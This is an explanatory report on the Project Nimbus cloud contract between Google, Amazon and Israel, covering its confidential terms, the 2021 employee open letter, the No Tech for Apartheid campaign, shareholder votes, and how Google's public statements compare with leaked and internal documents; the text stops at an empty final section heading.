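# No Tech for Apartheid and the early opposition to Google's Project Nimbus, 2021 to 2023

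## The Project Nimbus contract and its terms

Project Nimbus is the Israeli government's programme to move its computing to commercial clouds. The name also refers to the $1.2 billion contract to supply them, which Google and Amazon won in 2021. The Media Line's *Google, Amazon Employees Call to Cancel Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* reports that employees of both companies called on them to withdraw in an open letter that October, arguing that the technology would make Israeli discrimination against Palestinians "even crueler and deadlier". Google replied that the work was ordinary government computing under its usual rules. The parties keep the contract confidential, and much of the dispute since has been about what it allows Israel to do.

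### What a cloud provider sells, and what it sees

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software that run in its own data centres. Instead of buying servers, a customer pays to run its workloads on the provider's machines. Workloads are tasks and applications, such as a ministry's payroll or a program that searches photographs for faces, and the customer pays for what it uses. Providers also sell AI tools. Training materials for Nimbus users, obtained for The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022), covered Google's software for detecting faces, sorting images and tracking objects, along with AutoML, a service for training a model on the customer's own data. The customer can then download the model and run it offline, away from Google's machines.

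The provider normally sees little of this. It knows which services a customer has ordered and how heavily it uses them, because it bills for them, but it does not ordinarily open the files. Privacy is part of what it sells. In *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done* (Orbach, 2021), Boaz Maoz, the head of Google Cloud in Israel, gave this assurance about the government's data: "we don't look at it and don't read it." A year later a Google employee complained to The Intercept that the company had "no technical capacity to monitor what our customers are doing". *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, in Hürriyet Daily News, summarises a November 2026 report by The Guardian that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition and analysis of images of Palestinians. The Chinese account *以色列将350万张照片上传至云平台，通过人脸追踪巴勒斯坦人*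 (任, 2026) says a spokesperson for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, replied that it could not see the files its customers work on.

Cloud providers rely on written rules rather than inspection. These rules include terms of service and an acceptable use policy that lists what customers may not do. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that Google Cloud's standard rules forbid uses that violate other people's legal rights or that can cause death or serious harm. A provider can enforce such rules only if somebody notices a breach and the provider is free to act on it. In August 2025, journalists reported that the Israeli military was keeping intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some of its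 products. Whether Google or Amazon could do the same under Nimbus depends on the contract.

### From tender to contract

The government launched the programme in 2019 and planned to pick two suppliers, one with the main share and the other with a smaller one, according to Orbach (2021) in *Israel's Project Nimbus*. Microsoft, Oracle and IBM bid against Google and AWS. Orbach (2021) reported in *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners* that Oracle and Microsoft both went to court in the week before the result to try to delay it. The Finance Ministry named AWS and Google as the winners on 21 April 2021.

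The ministry announced the signed contracts on 24 May. *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* (Scheer, 2021) reported that its officials expected to begin moving data in about two months, in July. By mid-July Oracle was back in court, asking the Jerusalem District Court to cancel the result because AWS had filed late and attached a disclaimer to its bid. The judge had proposed halting the tender while the parties discussed the appeal. Maoz told Orbach that Google's contract was nonetheless "signed and sealed".

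Google and AWS won only the first phase of a four-phase project, which covers supplying the cloud infrastructure and services. Each phase had a separate tender, according to Solomon in *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services*. The consulting firm KPMG was chosen to help the government work out its policy for moving to the cloud. Dozens of smaller Israeli suppliers were to carry out the migration and build new systems. The ministry was still drafting the tender for the last phase, which covers controlling and optimising cloud use.

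The initial term is seven years, and the government may extend it to as many as 23 in total, according to the announcement *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* (Daniels, 2021). The plan depended on new data centres in Israel, six in all according to the peer-reviewed study *Migrating the state into corporate clouds*. Until these were ready, the companies were to serve the government from Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany. Google Cloud opened its Tel Aviv region (a local group of data centres) in 2022, and AWS planned to open its own in 2023.

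The contract's value of $1.2 billion, or 4 billion shekels, covers both companies. Reports give little detail on the split, though Orbach described AWS as the bigger winner. *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, published in The New York Times in December 2024, reported that Google had internally forecast revenue of $1.26 billion over seven years, slightly more than the headline value of the whole contract. That sum included sales to local governments and some health care providers. Google expected $733 million from central government, including $525 million from the Ministry of Defense. The $733 million alone would be about three-fifths of $1.2 billion, which is hard to reconcile with AWS being the bigger winner, so the forecast is better read as what Google hoped to sell than as its share of the award. In return for the contract, the companies committed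 to purchases and industrial cooperation in Israel worth 20 per cent of its value. Janes, a defence publisher, put that commitment at $200 million.

The military's place in the programme was public. In an April 2021 announcement quoted by The Intercept, the Finance Ministry said the new cloud was intended for "the government, the defense establishment and others". Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender*, published when the contract was awarded, named the Israel Defense Forces among the bodies that would move to it. A 63-page tender document, which the government first published in 2021 and updated as late as October 2023, lists bodies that must use the winning companies if they buy cloud services, unless two procurement committees grant an exemption. The list includes the Bank of Israel and two state-owned arms manufacturers, as The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms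 Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reported.

### Terms that were public in 2021

When Finance Ministry officials announced the signing on 24 May 2021, they said the contracts would ensure continued service even if the companies came under pressure to boycott Israel. The Times of Israel reported this alongside news that Google employees had asked management to review contracts with institutions such as the Israeli military. Asked whether the companies could shut services down, Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the ministry, said, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," and added that the ministry had considered such scenarios when it wrote the tender. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, repeated his remarks for an international readership.

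Google did not dispute any of this. That July, Orbach asked Maoz what would happen if employees demanded that Google cancel the contract. Maoz replied that Google listened to its staff, but that "the opinions of the employees don't affect the way we run our business", and that it would honour every word of the contract.

Ganz also disclosed that the contract barred the companies from refusing service to particular government bodies. This mattered at least as much to the employees, because without it Google could have kept the health and transport ministries as customers and turned the army away. An employee who followed the trade press in May 2021 could therefore know that the military was a customer and that the companies had agreed not to withdraw or choose which state agencies to serve. But that employee could not see the wording of the terms or how Google's own staff had interpreted them.

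Some of that came out in May 2025, when The Intercept published *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*, which drew on a confidential risk assessment from January 2021, before the award. Google's staff wrote that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software and was "not permitted to restrict" which services and data state bodies moved to its cloud. Those bodies included Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence service, and the Ministry of Defense. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a legal research centre in The Hague, reviewed portions of the documents and concluded that Google had limited ability to monitor Israel's use or interrupt service. Google declined to answer detailed questions. Its spokesperson repeated an earlier statement that the company had been "very clear" about the contract and the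 policies that govern it, and that "Nothing has changed."

Business for Social Responsibility, the consultancy Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military. The New York Times found that Google had done this in other countries but did not in Israel. The contract barred Google from choosing which services to provide or which agencies to serve, so it is hard to see how the company could have followed the recommendation.

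The penalties for breaking these terms became public in October 2025, when The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to +972, whose account The Wire republished, the contract forbids the companies from restricting Israel's use even when it breaches their terms of service, which rules out a step like Microsoft's. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The Finance Ministry confirmed that both companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests" and called the agreements confidential.

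### Terms that came out later

Google has repeatedly said that Nimbus customers agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. In December 2024 The Intercept quoted a contradictory statement from a 63-page overview of the contract on the Israeli government's procurement portal: "The Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". Israel had made the adjustments. The article also disclosed a December 2020 email in which a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, warned executives that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", and that the government could change the contract unilaterally. A Google spokesperson declined to discuss the adjusted terms, and the Finance Ministry refused to release them.

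This disclosure is harder to date than a leak because the tender document had been on a public website since 2021. Someone who read Hebrew and searched carefully might have found the clause years earlier, but the government updated the document periodically, so its original wording is uncertain. Employees had no access to the email or the adjusted terms.

How much the adjusted terms limit Google's power to enforce its own policies is still disputed. According to Google documents reviewed by The New York Times, the Israeli government told Google that it could suspend customers who violated its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre, warned that the providers could decide that facial recognition at checkpoints was misuse and switch it off from California. The leaked contract contradicts that, if the reporting on it is accurate. A Finance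 Ministry analysis among the leaked papers lists only three limits on Israel's use, which are that it may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. A later Google report, written after the company had won the contract, says that where Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading "most advantageous to the customer" would prevail. Google may have a right of suspension on paper, but on balance, the documents suggest it could not use that right if the Israeli government objected.

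Israeli officials feared that a foreign court might order Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbid them to tell Israel. According to the October 2025 reports, the contract requires the companies to send the Israeli government a coded payment within 24 hours of handing over the information. The sum in shekels is the telephone dialling code of the country concerned, followed by enough zeros to make four digits, so it is 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). A company that believes even the coded payment would break the court's order must instead pay 100,000 shekels, which signals a transfer without identifying the country. The contract calls the payments "special compensation". Israeli officials noted in the leaked documents that their demands "might collide" with American law.

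Amazon said it had no "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders", in a statement that Globes printed in full in *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and the Finance Ministry called the claim that its suppliers break the law baseless. None of the three denied that the clause exists, and neither company answered when asked whether it had ever made such a payment. The reports therefore establish that the companies promised to signal, but give no instance of their doing so.

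Employees in 2021 had no way to know of this arrangement, but its purpose was partly public by the following year. In July 2022 Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, told The Intercept that the head of Oracle's Israeli branch had publicly said one aim of Nimbus was to protect Israeli military data from a German government request on behalf of the International Criminal Court. Google's internal documents, published in 2025, include a related duty to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist Foreign Government Access Requests".

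### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google's employees had some reason to expect the company to listen, because protest had worked before. In 2018 they objected to Project Maven, under which Google's AI helped the Pentagon identify people in drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse the next year. The protest also led Google to publish its AI Principles in 2018, which ruled out AI for weapons, for surveillance and for any application "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Employees could judge Nimbus by these principles, but Israel was not bound by them. Google's consultants had recommended writing them into the contract, but the Israeli government did not add them. One employee told The Intercept in 2022 that Google interpreted the principles too narrowly for them to cover cloud customers. Google also could not let Nimbus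 lapse as it had Maven, because the option to extend the contract belongs to Israel. In February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from the principles. By October 2026 a group of employees at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had resigned over sales of AI for military use, as reported by וולמן (2026), in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה*.

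## The employees' open letter and the No Tech for Apartheid campaign

### How the opposition formed

Opposition to Nimbus at Google grew out of a quarrel among Jewish employees that began before the contract existed. The Forward's *At Google, Jewish employees battling for influence clash over Israel* traces the quarrel to the summer of 2020, when Google announced a $1 million gift to the Movement for Black Lives, whose 2016 charter had accused the United States of complicity in "genocide" against the Palestinians. The Jewglers, an employee group with 2,800 Jewish members, asked Google to pick another charity. Google went ahead, and months later agreed to give $100,000 each to four organisations the Jewglers had chosen, all of which fight antisemitism. A small anti-Zionist contingent opposed those gifts and complained that the Jewglers' administrators enforced a ban on political talk only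 against critics of Israel.

Ariel Koren, a product marketing manager, and Gabriel Schubiner, a software engineer, founded a separate group, Jewish Diaspora in Tech, which Google did not recognise. It had 250 members at Google in May 2021, according to Israel Hayom (2021), and Koren put its membership at more than 400 that October.

In May 2021 Israel and Hamas fought for eleven days. Israeli attacks killed nearly 250 people in Gaza, according to the figure the employees later used, and rocket fire from Gaza sent Google's staff in Tel Aviv to bomb shelters several times a day. The Jewglers asked Google for a statement of solidarity with Jews, who were being attacked in American cities. On 18 May The Verge published a letter to Google's executives from Jewish Diaspora in Tech. Its signers asked Google to listen to its Palestinian employees, fund Palestinian relief, acknowledge the violence,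 and reject any definition of antisemitism that covers criticism of Israel or Zionism. They also asked Google to review all its contracts and end those with institutions that support violations of Palestinian rights, "such as the Israeli Defense Forces". They did not mention Nimbus, though Google had won the tender a month before. Some Jewglers called the letter antisemitic and demanded that Google investigate the people who had released it.

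Amazon employees were organising separately. *Google, Amazon face new protests over contract with Israeli government and military* (Field, 2022) reports that a group of 10 to 15 people at each company wrote to executives in May, but neither got an official response. The two groups then found each other and formed a joint committee in June. One Palestinian member, quoted in Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community* (2022), described learning of the contract while relatives in Gaza ran from house to house for shelter.

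The companies normally celebrate contracts of that size, so the committee's members believed that executives had hidden this one from them to avoid protest. The Israeli government had announced the winners on 21 April, so only the contract's terms could have been secret.

### The letter of 12 October 2021

The committee's letter appeared in The Guardian on 12 October 2021. Its signers withheld their names because they feared retaliation. In the long excerpts quoted in Common Dreams' *'A Huge Deal'* (2021), they presented Nimbus as the latest case of a wider problem. They had watched both companies pursue contracts with the US Department of Defense, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE, the agency that detains and deports migrants) and police departments, and they saw a pattern of "militarization, lack of transparency, and avoidance of oversight".

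The employees demanded that Google and Amazon pull out of Project Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. They also made a much broader demand, that the companies end their contracts with "any and all militarized organizations" in the United States and abroad. Dropping Nimbus would have left Google far short of meeting this demand, since it was seeking Pentagon work at the time.

The employees also wrote that the companies had signed the contract "the same week" that Israel attacked Gaza. This is roughly right, since the Finance Ministry announced the signing on 24 May, three days after the ceasefire, but it had chosen the companies before the fighting began.

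### The argument and the objections to it

The employees' case, as they made it in the letter and in interviews and articles around it, has four steps:

1. Nimbus can extend Israel's surveillance of Palestinians and the growth of its settlements.
2. Google and Amazon cannot control how Israel uses the technology.
3. The people who build the technology share responsibility for what Israel does with it.
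4. The companies should therefore withdraw.

The employees feared that Israel would use the cloud to store camera footage, checkpoint photographs and biometric records, and to run the identification system that governs where Palestinians may go. Gizmodo's *Google and Amazon Workers Fill Streets to Protest Israel’s ‘Project Nimbus’* notes that the Israeli military already had a facial recognition programme in the West Bank called Blue Wolf. The employees feared that Nimbus would enlarge this existing surveillance. They also expected the Israel Land Authority, a state agency they accused of helping settlements expand, to use Nimbus.

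A Google spokesperson objected that the protesters were "misrepresenting the contract" and said it was for civilian ministries such as finance and healthcare. Israel's own announcements named the defence establishment as a customer, which partly rebuts this objection. In 2021 the employees could only predict how the military would use the cloud. In November 2026 The Guardian reported facial recognition on Amazon's cloud, which is the kind of use the employees had in mind. The claim about settlements has weaker support, because the Land Authority's status as a customer does not show what the cloud adds to its work.

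Koren told The Forward that the contract gave Google no say over which Israeli agency used the product or for what purpose. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2022), disagreed in its proxy statement, the document that goes to shareholders before a vote. It said that "robust policies and processes", its AI Principles and its terms of service governed all its work with military customers, and that Google Cloud does not deploy technology for surveillance that violates international norms. But its example of a foreign government bound by the acceptable use policy was Britain, and its reply did not mention Israel, although the shareholders had asked about Nimbus by name. The contract terms disclosed since then favour Koren's account.

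Responsibility is harder to settle with documents. The employees wrote that, as the people who keep the companies running, they were "morally obligated to speak out". Amazon's spokesperson said that AWS aimed to make its technology "available to all our customers, wherever they are located", which implies that a supplier of general-purpose computing does not have to judge each buyer. Schubiner rejected this on Democracy Now!'s *No Tech for Apartheid* (2022), arguing that providing such computing power to "a violent military" is "not a neutral act".

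The organisers compared themselves to Polaroid employees who protested in the 1970s after finding that their company was helping South Africa make its apartheid identity documents. The comparison is imperfect because Polaroid's product went directly into the documents, whereas a Google engineer may improve a storage system that both hospitals and armies use. This difference reduces an individual engineer's responsibility more than the company's, because executives chose this customer and accepted its terms.

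Schubiner and Bathool Syed, a content strategist at Amazon, argued in an NBC News essay excerpted by the Institute for Public Accuracy that cancelling the contract was the only ethical option left, because employees had "no ability to guarantee" that Israel would not use their work to abuse Palestinians. Taken alone, this standard would rule out nearly every cloud contract, since providers do not ordinarily see what their customers do. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that Israel is especially likely to commit abuses.

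There was also a practical objection to withdrawal, because the companies had promised not to stop service. Three other companies had bid, so Israel would still have had a possible supplier. Google and Amazon could have ended their own part in any abuse without necessarily preventing it.

The campaign's name refers to the accusation that Israel, the customer, practises apartheid. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem described Israel's rule over Palestinians as apartheid in January 2021, Human Rights Watch accused Israeli authorities of the crime of apartheid that April, and Amnesty International reached the same conclusion in February 2022. Israel rejects the charge. NewsBusters, a conservative media-watch site, called the employees' letter "wholly one-sided" because it left out Hamas's control of Gaza and the Palestinians' refusal of past offers of a state. The employees' demand to drop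 all militarised customers, including American ones, is a partial answer, since they were not holding Israel alone to this standard. The omission of Hamas matters when judging who was to blame for the fighting in May 2021, but it is less relevant to whether Israel would use the cloud to watch civilians in the West Bank.

### Signatures and allies

Counts of the letter's signatures differ mostly because they date from different days. The Media Line reported that more than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed when the letter was published. A day later the total had passed 500, according to Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers*. Koren said the Google figure alone was above 600 by 22 October, and the shareholders who cited the letter in 2022 put it at nearly 700. By September 2022 the organisers claimed more than 1,080 signatures at Google and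 more than 480 at Amazon. Those add up to more than 1,560, although the organisers also described the combined total as nearly 1,500.

Schubiner and Syed gave different figures in their NBC essay, published in the same week as the letter, claiming nearly 1,000 signatures at Amazon and more than 600 at Google. They may have included people who signed the letters of May 2021, which had drawn about 600 signatures at Google and hundreds at Amazon, but they did not explain the figures. All these numbers come from the organisers, and outsiders could not check an anonymous list. Even the highest figure for Google is less than 1 per cent of the 140,000 people it employed in 2021.

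On 13 October more than 40 organisations launched No Tech for Apartheid in support of the employees. Jewish Voice for Peace, an anti-Zionist Jewish group, and MPower Change, a Muslim digital campaigning group, led it. The others included Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, MediaJustice, a racial justice group, and the BDS movement, which calls for boycotts of Israel. These groups brought publicity and legal help that employees could not easily supply themselves. Palestine Legal, the National Lawyers Guild and the Center for Constitutional Rights wrote to remind both companies that the law protected employees who organised. At Google, members spoke at town halls and set up tables with fliers about Nimbus, according to OPB's *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (2024). The organisers also worked with students who refused jobs and internships at either company.

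Pro-Israel activists argued that the outside groups had manufactured the opposition. The Jerusalem Post reported that someone registered the campaign's web address two months before the letter appeared, and that 42 organisations had endorsed the campaign by launch day. Experts the newspaper consulted thought it unlikely that so many groups could have come together so quickly. This is good evidence that the letter and the launch were coordinated, and the employees themselves describe colleagues lining up dozens of organisations. But it does little to show that the employees' opposition was fake, because they had written to executives in May and formed their committee in June, before anyone registered the address.

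### Petitions and shareholder votes

The campaign began with a mass petition, through which almost 40,000 people wrote to executives at Google and Amazon. Neither company changed course. Field reports that the employees' letter drew no response.

In 2022, a group of Alphabet shareholders led by Raymond Daffner asked the board for a report reassessing its policies on work for "military and militarized policing agencies". The proposal cited Nimbus, Project Maven and a contract with US border police, and suggested that the report consider a policy of avoiding such customers. It would not have ended the Nimbus contract. Schubiner presented the proposal in a recorded message to the annual meeting on 1 June, where it lost by 544.7 million votes to 55.3 million. PRI's *Report on Policies Regarding Military and Militarized Policing Agencies* records the vote as 9.22 per cent in favour.

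That percentage understates support among ordinary investors. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares, mostly held by its founders, carry ten. The 44.4 million Class B shares had 444 million votes. If their holders cast all of them against the proposal, Class A holders cast 55.3 million votes for it and 100.6 million against, or about 35 per cent in favour. That is the maximum possible share, since any Class B votes cast in favour or not cast would lower it.

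Amazon's shareholders voted on a broader request, for an independent report on whether customers' use of the company's surveillance, computer vision or cloud storage products contributes to human rights violations. *Customer Due Diligence* (2022), from ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, gives the proposal's text, which listed five examples, including Nimbus, ICE and the government of the United Arab Emirates. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order, led the filing, and it won 40.3 per cent of the vote, according to ICCR's *Shareholder Proposals Appearing on the 2022 Amazon Proxy Ballot* (2022). Amazon has a single class of common stock, so its founder had no extra votes. Investors who cared only about American policing also had reason to vote yes, so the result does not show 40 per cent opposition to Nimbus. A similar proposal in another year won 34.2 per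 cent.

Some investors objected to Nimbus specifically. Kiran Aziz of KLP, Norway's largest pension fund and an investor in Google and Amazon, told Gizmodo in September 2022 that KLP was writing to both companies to demand transparency and ask them to rescind the project.

### Protests from 2022 to 2023

On 12 July 2022 activists from No Tech for Apartheid and No Tech for ICE, an older campaign against Amazon's work for immigration enforcement, interrupted the keynote speech at Amazon's cloud conference in New York. According to a Vice report reproduced by ACRE, a racial and economic justice group that took part, the audience of customers, entrepreneurs and AWS employees booed, and applauded when security guards carried protesters out. Ruth (2022), in *Cloud, Data, and Political Protests Mark the 2022 AWS Summit*, also describes a string of protesters disrupting the event. The protest won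 press coverage but evidently did not persuade the audience.

Employees were far more visible on 8 September, when they and their supporters rallied in New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Durham, North Carolina. They had gained momentum that summer when The Intercept reported on Google's training materials for Nimbus in July and Koren announced her resignation in late August. After her announcement, the Alphabet Workers Union, which had more than 1,100 members at Google, endorsed the campaign. Field reported that hundreds of tech workers took part across the four cities, including dozens outside Google's New York office. Their demands had grown since the letter. Waging Nonviolence (2022) lists relief funding for Palestinians and protection for employees' speech, as well as an end to Nimbus and a refusal of future defence contracts.

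Syed told Field that she expected protest to work because Amazon had suspended its sales of facial recognition to police for a year after employees objected. Google's employees also had the example of Maven. In both cases, however, the company could stop without breaking a promise to the customer, and thousands of Google employees had spoken out against Maven.

The campaign returned to Amazon's New York conference on 26 July 2023, where five people interrupted the keynote, according to JNS's *Anti-Israel protesters disrupt keynote speech at Amazon summit*. At the end of August, campaigners protested at Google's cloud conference in San Francisco.

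The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's war in Gaza escalated the dispute. In November, Muslim, Arab and Palestinian Google employees and anti-Zionist Jewish colleagues published an unsigned letter that complained of abuse at work and again called on the company to cancel Nimbus. In December, employees in San Francisco held a die-in, according to Novara Media's *Google’s Internal Rebellion Over Israel Goes Global*. British staff held their first protest in February 2024. That April, employees occupied Google's New York offices and the California office of the head of Google Cloud, as some of them recounted in The Nation, and Google fired dozens of people.

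Google and Amazon still held the contract in 2026, and its initial term was due to run until 2028. In June 2026, scores of graduates walked out of Stanford University's commencement as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took the stage, in a protest partly over Nimbus. The Jerusalem Post's *Google CEO booed at Stanford commencement over Israel contract* notes that the vast majority of graduates stayed seated.

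## What Google said the contract covered, and what documents show

Google answered the campaign mostly by describing the kind of work Nimbus was for. But a statement about what a cloud contract covers can refer to what the contract is for, what it permits, what the customer does with it, or what the provider can observe. Suppose Google sold Israel a cloud mainly to hold hospital records, on terms that also let the army use it, and the army then ran a targeting program there without Google's knowledge. Google could still truthfully say that the contract was for hospital records.

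### Google's statements from 2021 to 2024

When Google announced the contract in May 2021, it said it was "delighted to have been chosen to help digitally transform" Israel, a rem​ark The New York Times later quoted. The remark contains no commitment about who would use the cloud or why.

Google was more specific around the end of August 2022, after Koren announced her resignation. Computer Weekly's *Google workers oppose cloud contract with Israeli government* quotes a spokesperson as saying that government agencies would use Google's cloud for "everyday workloads such as finance, healthcare, transportation and education", but that the project was "not directed to highly sensitive or classified workloads". This describes what the contract is for, but Google did not say that the contract barred sensitive work or that Israel was doing none.

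On 8 November, a month into the war in Gaza, Engadget's *Google workers publish letter criticizing company’s Israel-Palestine ‘double standard’* (2023) printed a new version of Google's statement. Google now said Nimbus was "for" work that ministries ran on its commercial platform, and gave the same four fields as examples. It added that it did not direct its work at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". This exclusion is narrower than the one in 2022, when Google excluded highly sensitive work of every kind. A confidential database of soldiers' medical records, for example, would fall outside the purpose Google described in 2022, but the 2023 wording could allow it because medical records have little to do with weapons or intelligence.

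In a Bloomberg interview that November, described in Dixit's *'We don't see it in geopolitical context'* (2023), Sundar Pichai said that Nimbus had begun as a request for proposals from Israel's Ministry of Finance, and that Google saw its role as helping governments build digital infrastructure. The ministry did run the tender, but finance ministries buy for other departments. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, presented the remark alongside the Israeli government's description of Nimbus, which lists the Ministry of Defense and the military among the bodies leading the project with the Finance Ministry.

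In December Google went further and told the San Francisco Chronicle that Nimbus was not a military programme, according to KQED. Israel had named the military as a customer, so this claim is defensible only if Google meant the programme was not mainly military. At a Canadian parliamentary hearing, a Google representative said Nimbus was "not a contract with which I'm personally familiar", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, but then repeated the company's standard wording about weapons and intelligence almost exactly.

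The Intercept reported that by July 2024 Google had dropped the list of civilian fields from its statement and added that the ministries "agree to comply with" its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The contract terms that have since become public are strong evidence against this claim about what the contract permits.

Google did not describe in any of these statements what the Israeli military did with its cloud, or how the company would know. When some employees argued that Google's technology could be playing a role in the war, the company denied it, according to The New York Times, by repeating what Nimbus was "directed at", which described the project's purpose rather than its use.

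### The training materials of July 2022

A month before Google spoke of "everyday workloads", The Intercept published the first detailed account of what Nimbus customers could use. Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry found the address of a training portal in Israeli contracting documents and passed it to its reporters. The portal was meant for Nimbus users but open to anyone. Its documents and videos confirmed that Google was offering Israel the full set of machine-learning and AI tools on its commercial cloud.

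One of these, Cloud Vision, analyses images with a model that Google has already trained. Google limited it to detecting whether a picture contains a face and left out face recognition, which identifies the person. But AutoML let Israel train new models on its own data for almost any purpose, so an agency with enough labelled photographs could try to build a face recognition tool itself.

A Google employee who reviewed the materials worried about Cloud Vision despite its limit. The employee said that software could comb through surveillance footage in a way no human could, and that recognising objects was "useful for targeting". In 2020, US Customs and Border Protection had already chosen the same Google tools to process images from its surveillance towers.

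Customers could also run AutoML models offline. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the AI auditing company Parity, said that body cameras, traffic cameras or phones could then become surveillance devices and "Google may not even know it's happening".

The materials also promoted sentiment analysis, software meant to read emotions from faces, speech and writing. Google demonstrated it on the giant grinning face at the entrance to Luna Park, an amusement park in Sydney. The software rated the grin "very unlikely" to show any of the emotions on its list. It identified the place as an amusement park with 64 per cent confidence and as a place of worship with 83 per cent confidence. Microsoft had announced the month before that it would stop offering emotion detection on its cloud because the technique lacked a scientific basis.

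In a recorded webinar, an audience member asked whether Nimbus could process data to determine if somebody was lying. The Google engineer running the session replied, apparently joking, "I'm a bit scared to answer that question," then said that in principle it could. A second Google representative explained that a customer with the right data could use Google's computers to train a model to estimate, from a voice, the likelihood that the speaker was lying. Researchers have widely rejected this kind of lie detection. Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University who studies emotional AI, called the exchange "disturbing", and a Google employee said the answer should have been no. Nobody showed that the questioner went on to build a lie detector, so the exchange is better evidence of careless salesmanship than of Israel having such a system.

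The materials mentioned training courses for particular agencies and gave the Ministry of Defense as an example. This small detail is hard to reconcile with the four civilian fields that Google listed a month later. But most of the materials were standard Google Cloud training that the company had used elsewhere, and they did not specify how Israel would use the tools. Object tracking also has civilian uses, such as counting cars for a transport ministry. The Intercept had established what Google was selling and that Google expected the Defense Ministry to be among the users. Google did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

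### Whether the AI Principles covered cloud customers

The AI Principles were promises about what Google itself would design or deploy. If the Israeli army trained a model with AutoML and used it at a checkpoint, Google could argue that the army had deployed it. The employee who spoke to The Intercept in 2022 said Google interpreted the principles in roughly this way and did not apply them to companies and governments that bought its cloud services. When Defense One, a defence news site, asked how the principles fitted with Google's Pentagon work, a spokesperson replied that they meant "our technology can be used fairly broadly by the military".

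Google gave other audiences a different impression. Alphabet told its shareholders in 2022 that its AI principles governed its work with military customers, and Google's representative at the Canadian hearing said that the company's AI products were "anchored in our AI principles", according to openparliament.ca.

At a staff meeting on 30 October 2024, employees asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company made sure that Nimbus was consistent with the principles. Walker replied that the contract was not designed for classified military information and that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to the acceptable use policy and terms of service, according to a transcript that The Intercept obtained. Those rules are separate from the principles, so his reply did not answer the question. The policy does forbid violating other people's legal rights, but in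 an internal report written after Google won the contract, staff treated it mainly as a defence against illegal content such as sexual imagery and computer viruses, according to The Intercept. They saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would break the policy because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself", a standard that a surveillance system could easily meet.

The principles could still have guided Google's decision to bid. Google told The New York Times that it reviewed such contracts through "a consistent process" that included compliance with the principles. After Google signed the contract, the principles gave it little leverage over Israel, because Israel had not accepted them as contract terms.

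### What Google expected before it signed

Four months before the May 2021 announcement, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants wrote in documents for executives that Nimbus included "sensitive customers" such as the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet. They warned that Google's services might contribute to human rights violations, and gave Israeli activity in the West Bank as an example. The New York Times reported this in December 2024. Employees had raised much the same concern in their October 2021 open letter, and Google had accused the campaign of misrepresenting the contract.

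The staff recommended that Google seek further assurances from Israel, though The Intercept could not establish whether Israel gave any. The consultants also advised checking that customers were using the services as intended. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to be told of the risks and approve the bid personally.

Google's revenue forecast is the best evidence of what the company thought the contract was for. Google expected about 72 per cent of its central government revenue to come from the Ministry of Defense. It could truthfully name finance, healthcare, transport and education as examples of its customers' work, but that list left out by far the largest customer. The forecast does not show what the ministry would run on Google's cloud, which could include routine systems such as payroll and email. Google also estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion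 between 2023 and 2027, partly from civilian customers such as banks and the drug maker Teva.

The documents are more consistent with Google's statements about classified work. According to internal documents that The Intercept reviewed, Nimbus would carry unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, while a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, would handle classified work. Google did not respond when asked whether it was involved in Natrolite. If the work was divided this way, Google was right that Nimbus was not for classified material. But Shin Bet is an intelligence service, and unclassified data can still help it watch people.

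Google's claim about "highly sensitive" work is harder to defend, at least as a description of what the contract permits. Nimbus includes an online marketplace of other companies' software, and The Intercept reported that a document on its rules allows agencies to move in "vital systems of high sensitivity level". Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances. They would receive information from the state that they could not share with the rest of the company, and would take part in joint drills with security agencies. Google's staff noted that its cloud business had this arrangement with no other country.

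### Military use of Google's services

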